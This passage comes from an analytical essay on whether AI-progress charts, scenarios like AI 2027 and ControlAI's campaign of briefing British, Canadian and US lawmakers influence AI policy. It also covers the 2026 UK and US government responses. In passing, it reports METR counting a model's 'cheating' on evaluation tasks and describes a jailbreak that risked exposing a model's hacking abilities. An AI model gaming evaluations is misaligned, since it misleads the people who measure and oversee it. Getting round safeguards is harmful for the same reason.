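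The Clock's effect would be easier to study than that of METR's chart, because the *Bulletin* usually makes its announcement in late January, whatever else is happening. A pollster could ask the same people about nuclear war a week before the announcement and a week after it. So far, the Clock's long life and worldwide press coverage show that a simple symbol can keep getting attention, but they don't show that the attention leads to anything.

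### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI changes much faster than the climate. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce a full assessment, and each assessment's main message is similar to the last one's. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about a thousandfold in six years. Each update to an AI indicator therefore contains more news than a climate report does, and people can soon see whether earlier warnings were right. Fast change also leaves less time to study the effects. Carmichael and colleagues had 54 quarters of data and considered that too few for firm conclusions. METR's chart will not be that old until 2038. An indicator can also miss a fast event entirely. The Clock's hands did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which began and ended within two weeks.

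About half of Americans use chatbots, whereas few people have direct experience of nuclear weapons. People can compare a claim about AI progress with what they have seen a chatbot do, which may make an accurate chart easier to believe. That experience won't necessarily make them worry. Columbia Climate School notes that people in Britain whose homes had flooded became more concerned about climate change, but a flood is purely harmful. In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, British participants who tried generative AI came to like it more.

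AI campaigners are at the greatest disadvantage on expert agreement. Between 97% and 99.9% of the scientific literature supports the conclusion that humans are changing the climate, yet even telling people this hardly changed how worried they were. The researchers who ran the 27-country study suspect that 88% agreement on a crisis may have been too low to persuade people, since earlier studies had found that small signs of dissent weaken such messages. AI experts disagree far more about the future. Even within the *AI 2027* team, two authors have given median dates for AGI that were five years apart. A chart of what models have already done partly avoids this problem.

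AI campaigners still have an advantage because the parties are less divided on AI than on climate. In 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Gallup that they worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming. The gap was 27 points by 2001 and 44 by 2016. Most supporters of both parties think AI development is too fast, but the division may be growing more quickly than it did on climate. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity, and by September 2026 they were 17 points apart.

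Concern about the climate doesn't have to divide voters by party. In the Ipsos poll of August 2021, 30% of Conservative supporters and 33% of Labour supporters named the environment as a big issue. British climate campaigners had recruited MPs from all the main parties before the Climate Change Act of 2008, although that doesn't prove that they prevented a split among voters. In the United States, Brulle and Jenkins concluded that education alone was unlikely to raise concern and that communication had to be part of a broader political strategy. If party leaders shape concern about AI as strongly as they appear to have shaped concern about the climate, persuading a few prominent Republicans and Democrats to speak about AI together would do more than showing the public another chart.

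## What a campaign of briefing lawmakers achieved

The advocacy group ControlAI has spent two years trying to win over politicians one at a time. Its work in Britain is the best-documented campaign of this kind on AI. The group publishes its own figures, two sympathisers have compared it with older British campaigns, and parliamentary records show what its supporters said and proposed.

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence. Andrea (2026), who summarised the group's results, argues that governments will make the real sacrifices a ban requires only if they first understand the danger. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, calls this focus on awareness a deliberate bet that the danger must become common knowledge before anyone can address it.

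### From a first email to a bill

García Martínez leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians and began briefing them in September 2024. The group had no contacts in Parliament, so its staff approached lawmakers they had never met. When a lawmaker agreed to meet, usually two staff members explained the risk of extinction from superintelligence and asked the lawmaker to sign a public statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak or write about the risk, and to question ministers, arrange debates or propose changes to the law.

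By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the total and members of the House of Lords 35%. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The four-sentence statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Signatories therefore don't themselves say that AI could cause extinction, nor do they ask for a ban. Even so, the MPs and parliamentary staff who saw the statement early on predicted that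 the word "extinction" would put everyone off.

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to a comparison of campaigns that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. About 46 were MPs, a similar number were peers, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

García Martínez reports that the first ten signatures came slowly and the next 30 to 40 at a steady pace. After that, growth sped up because supporters introduced colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had. The totals don't show that the acceleration lasted. The group passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about a year after the start date lgonza uses, an average of roughly eight a month. It added about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026)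 still gave the number as more than 125. The staff may have turned to debates and bills by then, or they may already have recruited the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade.

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Lord Fairfax opened the first by asking the government to protect humanity from risks that included extinction. He feared there might be only about five years to do so. Lord Hunt opened the second, on an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me". On 3 February, Baroness Berger, who by July was leading the campaign in Parliament, asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026).

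In March, with ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened national security, critical infrastructure or many lives. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had written. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that it would create criminal offences, with possible prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Bills without government backing have little chance of becoming law, and members often propose them to draw attention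 to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

### Who agrees to a briefing, and what a signature is worth

According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the lawmakers who were not yet supporters when ControlAI briefed them went on to sign. That rate may not hold for the rest of Parliament, because lawmakers who agree to meet a stranger about AI are probably more interested in or worried about the subject than those who ignore the email. About 46 MPs signed, which is only 7% of the 650 in the House of Commons.

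Many lawmakers also signed without a briefing. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. If all had been first briefings with lawmakers who didn't yet support the campaign, and 48.5% had led to a signature, they would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, must have come from lawmakers who signed by email or before their meeting began.

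Some of the lawmakers who were briefed might also have signed without a briefing. Suppose 30 out of every 100 would have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the statement. The briefings would then have caused 18 or 19 of the 48 or 49 signatures per 100 meetings. Nobody knows the true number, but ControlAI could estimate it by taking the lawmakers willing to be briefed, briefing a random half first, and sending the others only the statement. When Zelizer randomised briefings in an American state legislature, they raised support for bills by about five percentage points.

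Some signatures also matter more than others. Unlike peers, MPs may have to defend theirs to voters at the next election. But a peer can bring authority that most MPs lack. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Lord Browne among the leading supporters, and his background as a former defence secretary helps a campaign that presents superintelligence as a security threat. One signature can also represent a whole party's MPs, as when Martin Champoux signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois".

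### Comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. They recommend giving it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed all this and published enough data for others to redo the calculations.

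Two of the eight are poor matches, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors. The table gives rates for the other six, calculated from lgonza's figures. A staff-year is one person working on Parliament for one year. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many people worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Aim | Names per month | Names per staff-year | MPs per month |
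|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | 7.8 | 31 | 2.9 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | A climate change law | 9.8 | 6–12 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 7.3 | 17–29 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 3.7 | 22–45 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | 1.4 | 8–33 | – |
| Results UK | International development | 0.8 | 1–2 | – |
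| Conservative Environment Network (at its peak) | Conservative support for the environment | 0.7 | 2–3 | – |

The Big Ask gathered signatures about 25% faster than ControlAI. Its pace may have been higher, because the table averages its 412 signatures over three and a half years. The government announced a climate bill after 18 months, and if all the signatures had come by then, the rate would have been 23 a month. But the Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament and about 200,000 members of the public writing to their MPs. Its MPs also signed an early day motion, which formally records an opinion but commits them to very little. The campaign still won what it asked for, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

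Zero Hour may have signed up as many parliamentarians per member of staff as ControlAI. lgonza ranks ControlAI ahead, but this is true only if Zero Hour had more than about 1.4 people working on Parliament, and the estimate is one to two. The two campaigns recruited MPs at the same monthly rate, but ControlAI signed up about 12 MPs per staff-year and Zero Hour between 17 and 35. The comparison of MPs matters more for a campaign that wants a new law, since the House of Commons can eventually overrule the Lords on most bills.

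The rate also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez was already asking parliamentarians to sign in September. Counting from September gives ControlAI 6.3 signatories a month and, if three people worked on the campaign throughout, 25 per staff-year.

The People's Pledge recruited at nearly the same pace as ControlAI, which lgonza attributes to the Pledge's far greater resources. But according to the same data, the Pledge had four to six staff in total, while ControlAI had nine to 15, some of whom worked on the media or on other countries. The Pledge had other advantages. A wealthy Labour donor chaired it, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum.

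ControlAI's subject was much less familiar than those of the other campaigns. Before its campaign, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the US congressman Ted Lieu. The other campaigns were also well known and fairly successful, so they set a high standard for comparison. But ControlAI also had advantages. The British government had already promised binding regulation, so the campaign's statement could ask it to keep that promise. The group also had wealthy backers, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

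ControlAI therefore recruited lawmakers quickly for a small group with a strange-sounding message, though it was not clearly more efficient than Zero Hour. The comparison is less encouraging about whether lawmakers' support leads to laws. lgonza points out that the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, which contributed to the Brexit referendum, both built wide public support as well as lobbying MPs. Campaigns can also lose supportive MPs at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

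### The government's answer

On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the earlier statement with 125 signatures, because its signatories asked only for regulation. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

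Ministers control most of what becomes law, and ControlAI has had little access to them. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These figures can't be used to compare the two sides' total influence, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers, whose meetings aren't publicly registered. But its limited access to ministers helps explain why support in Parliament had not become government policy.

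Then, on 30 November, Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The government announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The table compares the announcement and earlier government statements with what ControlAI and its supporters had asked for.

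| Request | Government's position by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treat superintelligence as a security threat | Burnham acknowledged in September that AI posed risks to national security |
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | The announcement asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing, but contained no AI bill |
| Emergency power to shut down AI systems | The announcement promised to pass the cybersecurity bill but did not mention this power |
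| A ban on superintelligence | Refused in September |
| An international agreement through the G20 | Promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use |

The G20 is the closest match, and the campaign's supporters raised it first. Sobel argued in a July article that AI safety should be part of Britain's presidency, and the letter repeated the request two months before Burnham's announcement. The campaign may therefore have had some influence, but any government that wanted an international agreement would probably have thought of using its own presidency.

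The Prime Minister's Office explained Burnham's warning differently, saying he had spoken to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, and to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute had warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham told MPs the prospect of AI building better AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". An attack using AI tools had also just disrupted Britain's welfare department.

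The announcement does not mention ControlAI or the letter. The campaign may still have had some influence, since politicians don't always credit the people who lobby them, but the other causes were enough to explain Burnham's call without it.

Several other events had already pushed AI up the agenda in Westminster. After the Hugging Face incident in July, the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about AI safety (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In September, Burnham faced questions in Parliament after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Burnham had also recently replaced Keir Starmer, and by late July, more than a month before the letter, the new government had an AI minister who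 attended Cabinet.

Another group, PauseAI, was also campaigning. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, the opening speaker thanked two people from PauseAI for help with preparation, according to Westminster Brief. In October 2026, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, wanted binding rules and an international agreement. These demands closely resemble ControlAI's, but the similarity doesn't show where he got them.

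One well-placed supporter can also connect a campaign to more official work. Three days after the letter, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a new AI law and a single AI regulator. But the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) is about protecting people's rights, for instance when AI is used in decisions about them. A committee could make these recommendations without believing that superintelligence is possible.

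ControlAI's influence is clearest in the bill it wrote, the amendment it helped to draft and Lord Hunt's debate, in which it supported him. Without the group, there would have been no such bill in September, and probably far fewer parliamentarians on record about superintelligence. lgonza calls ControlAI the major contributor to parliamentarians speaking out, arguing that legislators outside the UK had not acknowledged the risk of extinction as strongly. That reasoning is weak on its own, because Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit and has had a well-funded testing institute since 2023.

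### Canada, Germany and the United States

Canada is a useful test of whether the method works outside Britain. One staff member, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau, briefed about 100 lawmakers there in roughly nine months. ControlAI reports that he briefed 34 in February 2026 alone. The Canadian statement goes further than the British one by calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" system to prohibit superintelligence.

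More than 30 MPs and senators supported the Canadian campaign at its launch, days before the government released its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. By November 2026 there were over 40. If all the early supporters were among the roughly 100 lawmakers Buteau briefed, about a third of those briefed signed, compared with nearly half in Britain. One would expect a lower rate for a stronger demand. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists Conservatives, an independent and several senators among the signatories, so support was not limited to one party.

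The Canadian result makes it harder to attribute ControlAI's success in Britain to British circumstances alone. But Canada has its own advantages. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI, both work there. Hinton endorsed the statement, and Buteau had previously worked with Bengio.

Canadian committees also held hearings on the risks of AI, which Andrea attributes to ControlAI's work. At one House of Commons hearing, a witness named Leahy urged Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. The next witness, Gabriel Alfour, told the committee that he helped found ControlAI. The group's staff have appeared before four committees. These hearings are a form of policymaker attention, but when campaigners supply some of the witnesses, the number of warnings in the record reflects their access rather than how many legislators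 they convinced.

Briefing lawmakers has produced fewer public results outside Britain. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany has listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. Both efforts started later than the British one, so it is too early to say whether the briefings work less well in those countries.

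### Videos, books, open letters and emails

ControlAI also tries to reach lawmakers through the public. According to Andrea's summary, which covers December 2024 to January 2026, the group worked on 14 videos with online creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. Over 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the United States.

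These emails seem to have produced few signatures directly. People on ControlAI's British mailing list sent over 10,000, and lgonza estimates these led to five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of the briefings led to a signature. But emails cost the group very little, and García Martínez believes they made MPs more aware of the issue. If an MP agreed to a meeting because constituents had written, and then signed, the signature would be credited to the briefing even though the emails had helped to win it.

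The effect of the videos is even harder to measure. The 20 million subscribers are the creators' potential audience, and the total double-counts anyone who follows two of the channels. Many subscribers never watch a given video, and some live in countries where ControlAI isn't active. View counts would be more informative, but they don't show how many people watched to the end, and they have the same limits as the audience figures for *AI 2027*. Even if all 30,000 people who wrote to lawmakers had found the campaign through the videos, they would equal only 0.15% of the subscriber total.

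Other groups were trying to reach the same public, so ControlAI's count of messages sent to MPs through its website may include some that those groups inspired. The Future of Life Institute (2025) made videos and ran a $100,000 creative contest on keeping the future human. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* describes the group's film screening and recommends YouTube videos and podcasts, including an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

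Occasionally a book or open letter can be linked to a specific political act, which is easier to follow than sales or views. The MP who opened the December 2025 debate thanked PauseAI and the writer of *Driven to Extinction*, a book about superintelligence. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for an international prohibition, and its writer had recently signed an open letter calling for one. Both people acted publicly after encountering the book or letter, but they may have been looking for support for a view they already held.

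A campaign could measure a video's effect by counting constituents' emails, because each one goes to a particular lawmaker. It could advertise the video in randomly chosen constituencies and compare how many people wrote to their MP there and elsewhere. It could count again some months later to find out whether viewers kept writing.

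## Who cites the charts and scenarios, and for what decisions

ControlAI wrote a bill, so its contribution to that bill is easy to see. But the people who make charts and scenarios of AI progress rarely draft laws, so researchers have to trace their influence by looking for their work in interviews, speeches, official reports and rules, and then working out what difference it made.

A citation shows that someone close to a decision saw the chart, but the chart influenced the decision only if the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose a parliamentary committee prints METR's chart in a report that recommends safety tests for new AI models by 2027. If the members had already agreed on this after a cyberattack, the chart is only an illustration. But if they had planned to wait until 2030 and chose an earlier date after learning how fast time horizons were doubling, the chart changed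 the deadline. The printed report would look the same either way, but an earlier draft or an account by someone who was in the room could show which happened.

The effect of a scenario also depends on what decision-makers would have read or watched instead. In *AI #117*, thezvi quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who points out that senior politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, and that the alternative to a careful essay may be a pundit on a business news channel. A scenario could therefore improve an official's understanding of AI without changing any decision that an outsider can identify.

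### Vice President Vance and *AI 2027*

US Vice President JD Vance is probably the most senior politician known to have read *AI 2027*. Douthat interviewed him in Rome for a *New York Times* podcast in May 2025, about seven weeks after the scenario came out (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). Douthat mentioned that his previous guest, Kokotajlo, had prophesied imminent doom from AI. A few minutes later Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the scenario or discuss its plot.

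By then Vance had said that job losses were not among his main worries about AI. He argued that technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and gave the example that there are more bank tellers now than when cash machines arrived. He agreed that he was predicting a relatively slow pace of change. He was more afraid that teenagers would find human company less satisfying than chatbots, and that AI would end cybersecurity, leaving no bank account safe.

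Reading *AI 2027* may have added to Vance's concern, but he didn't adopt its timetable and still expected AI to change work slowly.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that China would keep going if the United States paused, and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He also said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and hoped that Pope Leo XIV would.

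Readers drew opposite conclusions from this answer. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a hostile review of the scenario, argues that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously rather than treat it as a gift to China, it "appears to have failed completely". thezvi was pleasantly surprised. He thought Vance was open to a pause if one were needed and China joined in, and called that a good opening bid.

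thezvi's reading goes beyond what Vance said. Vance asked whether China would pause too, but he never said that the United States would do so if it did. The hostile reading has a different weakness, which is that it ignores what Vance might have said without the scenario. American officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for years, and an official who thought only in those terms would probably have rejected a pause outright. Douthat had also brought up the arms race in his question, so the answer is poor evidence that *AI 2027* put China in Vance's mind.

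The leaders in the scenario's disastrous "race" ending fear losing to China, as Vance does. Some readers may take this as a warning against racing, while others may conclude mainly that China is close behind.

Showing that *AI 2027* influenced Vance would require his answer to the same question from before he read it, or a decision he made differently afterwards. No such decision is publicly known. Even some admirers of the scenario said at the time that engaging a vice president was still far from changing the administration's priorities. They advised its authors to spend less time on research and more on meeting officials, answering their objections and drafting specific measures.

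The interview also shows how a chart can reach a politician without being cited. Anyone who reads *AI 2027* gets a conclusion based partly on METR's time horizons, even if they have never heard of METR. A search for "METR" in Vance's speeches would miss this.

### Background, argument and rule

A document can cite an indicator as background, as an argument, or as the basis for a rule. A background citation describes the situation, and removing it would not change the conclusion. A citation used as an argument gives a reason to act. One used as the basis for a rule determines whom the rule covers or when it applies. For example, a law could use METR's measure to require safety tests for every model with a time horizon above 40 hours.

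Background mentions are the easiest citations to find and the least informative. For instance, Jacobson and colleagues, who are academics rather than officials, cite the AI Index for the figure that state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022. The AI Index covers laws and investment as well as test scores, so a count of its citations can include some that pass on nothing about how fast AI is improving.

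Policymakers don't always give a source when they argue from AI progress. In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the current EU budget was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it the following year. thezvi, who quotes her, took the practical conclusion to be that the budget should be more flexible. The quotation doesn't mention a chart, report or expert, so it doesn't show where the forecast came from.

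The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has used METR's time horizons to argue for safeguards against misuse. Defenders of the chart have cited this as an example of how it informs governments, but it shows only that an advocate offered them the evidence, not that any government acted on it. The International AI Safety Report has more official standing, but it makes no recommendations, so an official who cites it has to make their own argument.

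No law or executive order appears to base a rule on a time horizon, and lawmakers might avoid doing so because the result can depend on how METR scores cheating. Under the hypothetical 40-hour rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if METR counted its cheating as failure but would need testing if METR excluded those runs, which would give a company's lawyers an easy objection.

A general measure of progress also fits badly with how legislators have handled AI so far. Jacobson and colleagues describe "subsystem shopping", in which people who want a law attach AI to whichever existing policy area offers the least resistance. Early bills dealt with AI in areas such as insurance pricing and automated vehicles. A legislator writing rules for insurers needs to know whether pricing software discriminates, and the newest model's time horizon helps little with that. The same study found that lawmakers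 of both parties deferred to nonpartisan experts in this early period. Researchers who measure AI could benefit from that deference, as long as both parties continue to see them as neutral.

### The American measures of June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration took two steps on access to new AI models. They make a good test case because they addressed AI progress itself rather than a particular use of AI.

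President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

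The order does not mention METR's chart, the AI Index, the International AI Safety Report or *AI 2027*. Press reports connect it with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), Mythos prompted the administration to speed up its existing work on AI policy. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led that work and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to strengthen cyber defences as models like Mythos expose vulnerabilities.

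The order doesn't mention Mythos either. Executive orders seldom explain where their ideas came from, so the absence of METR's chart proves very little. The evidence that Mythos influenced the order is the timing, the meeting with Amodei and the reporting on what the administration was trying to do. No comparable evidence has emerged for any of the charts or scenarios. They might have contributed to the work that was under way before Mythos, but the reports don't explain what started that work.

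The second step was even more clearly a response to particular models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that might have given outsiders access to Fable's hacking abilities. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because the government had no formal tests or agreed thresholds to base it on. It adds that the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, which makes the motive hard to judge.

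Officials therefore seem to have reacted to what specific models could do, and only once those models existed. A trend chart should in principle help them act sooner. If leading models' abilities double every few months, a government can start designing tests before a dangerous model arrives, as Whittlestone and Clark recommended in 2021. But METR's chart combines many kinds of software task, so it would not have shown officials when AI would become good enough at hacking to threaten banks.

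The government may now be using progress measurements to apply a rule, but the public can't check because the order's test is classified. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, reports that the administration finalised its framework for developers in early August and declined to publish it. The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only. Officials may have borrowed tasks or methods from public indicators, or built everything themselves.

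The Congressional Research Service could present such indicators to legislators with more authority than a campaigner has. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short guide to the order published in July, doesn't mention any of them. It does point out that the order leaves unclear who has the resources and technical role to develop the tests, a need the indicators might help to meet. It also suggests that Congress consider whether to make testing compulsory for some models. A compulsory scheme would need a threshold that developers could check for themselves, so public measurements would have a better chance of entering the law than they had in June.

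### Who follows whom

Single documents can't show whether politicians generally take their cue from the public, the press or one another. Some political scientists have tried to find out by comparing when each group talks about an issue.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with messages about AI from the US Congress between 2017 and the start of 2021. He classified the messages by whether they presented AI as a matter of economics, competition between countries or ethics, then tested whether changes in the public's messages came before changes in Congress's.

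One of his methods was vector autoregression. In its simplest form, it predicts attention in Congress with an equation like this:

C(today) = a + b × C(yesterday) + c × P(yesterday) + error

Here C is how much members of Congress post about AI, and P is how much the public does. The b term accounts for Congress's tendency to keep talking about whatever it was talking about the day before. If c is still clearly above zero, the public's posts help predict what Congress will post next, and researchers say the public leads. A second equation, with P on the left, tests whether Congress leads the public.

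Schiff found that when the public's overall attention to AI rose, attention from Congress followed. But when he looked at how people talked about AI, this held only for economics. More public discussion of AI's ethical implications was not followed by more of it from Congress. This fits the message tests in which warnings about jobs did best, although Schiff measured what politicians talked about, not what they came to believe.

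Public posts about AI can come before congressional posts without causing them. If a company releases an impressive model on Monday, members of the public might post about it that day, while congressional offices, where staff have to approve each message, post on Wednesday. The public would then lead Congress in the data even if no legislator had read any of the public's posts. The study also ends almost two years before ChatGPT, when people who posted about AI were a much more specialised group than they are today.

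*Bottom Up?* (2026) uses similar methods to study state legislators, but does not focus on AI. Its researchers collected more than 122 million Twitter messages that state and national actors sent in 2018 and 2021, and used machine learning to sort them by issue. State legislators consistently followed the debates of members of Congress. The researchers also found strong evidence that state legislators followed the public in their own states, and moderate evidence that they followed regional media.

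If AI works like other issues, a campaign can reach state legislators in at least two ways besides briefing them directly: through members of Congress who talk about AI, or through state residents who do. Stories in regional newspapers look somewhat less promising. However, state legislators may post about the same issues as members of Congress because their national party sends both the same talking points. In that case, persuading one member of Congress would have little effect on state legislators.

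Public consultations are a more formal way for citizens to reach government, but the evidence on them is discouraging. *Lost in Translation*, by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson, examines consultations on AI in three countries. The table uses figures from George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), with rates calculated from each country's approximate population.

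| Country | Submissions | Submissions per million people | Visible effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | 19 | Limited adjustments |
| United States | 326 | 1 | No clear changes |
| Colombia | 73 | 1.4 | No clear changes |

Governments made it hard to take part in their consultations. The American one had 52 highly technical sub-questions, and Colombia released its draft plan only two days before its consultation. Most of the submissions came from academics, companies and policy insiders.

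Moreno and Aaronson found that officials rarely showed whether or how comments had shaped a decision. The university's summary concludes that governments "aren't actually listening", which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Officials may have changed their minds without recording why, just as officials drafting an executive order may have seen a chart that they never cite. Still, comments that mattered a great deal would probably have left more trace.

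These results are consistent with Schiff's, since a legislator can respond to public discussion of AI by posting about it without changing any policy. The consultations also drew so few submissions that an organised campaign could easily dominate one. If the 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tools to write to lawmakers each made a submission, they would outnumber the submissions in all three countries by about 33 to one. Officials would then have reason to treat the responses as a measure of the campaign's mailing list rather than of public opinion.

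### Whether progress charts speed up AI

People outside government also use these charts. Some AI safety researchers object that measuring general progress helps investors and AI companies more than the public, and may make AI advance faster.

In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the prominent venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. They extended METR's trend, in which the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every seven months. They concluded that agents should work reliably on tasks that take an expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. Their forecast looks cautious so far, since GPT-6 Astra can probably already complete tasks of roughly a working day 80% of the time.

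The objection is that the chart gives more power to investors and AI companies, the side that is creating the danger. They gain when AI replaces labour, while everyone else bears much of the risk, including lost jobs and possible catastrophe. Evidence that AI will keep improving encourages investment, and venture capitalists tend to follow one another, so one firm's enthusiasm can bring in more money. Ordinary people learn less from the chart because many of them use AI every day and already have a fair idea of what it can do.

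One critic who makes this argument built a task for METR's test set and later regretted it. He would prefer measurements that, unlike time horizons, suggest how AI should change. For example, a test of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning gives companies a reason to build models that people can monitor.

The standard of proof for governments should also apply to Sequoia. Grady and Huang's article proves that they used METR's trend in an argument, but not that the firm invested more because of it, since venture capitalists can also see the sales figures of the companies they back. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that optimists cite METR's chart as evidence that human-level AI is near, while people worried about safety cite it as evidence that disaster is near.

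The claim that the public already knows what AI can do is also weak. The critic concedes that most people's impressions are about six months old, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons more than triple in that time. In Anthropic's survey, the public and the company's staff differed mainly about where AI was heading, which people can't learn from using a chatbot.

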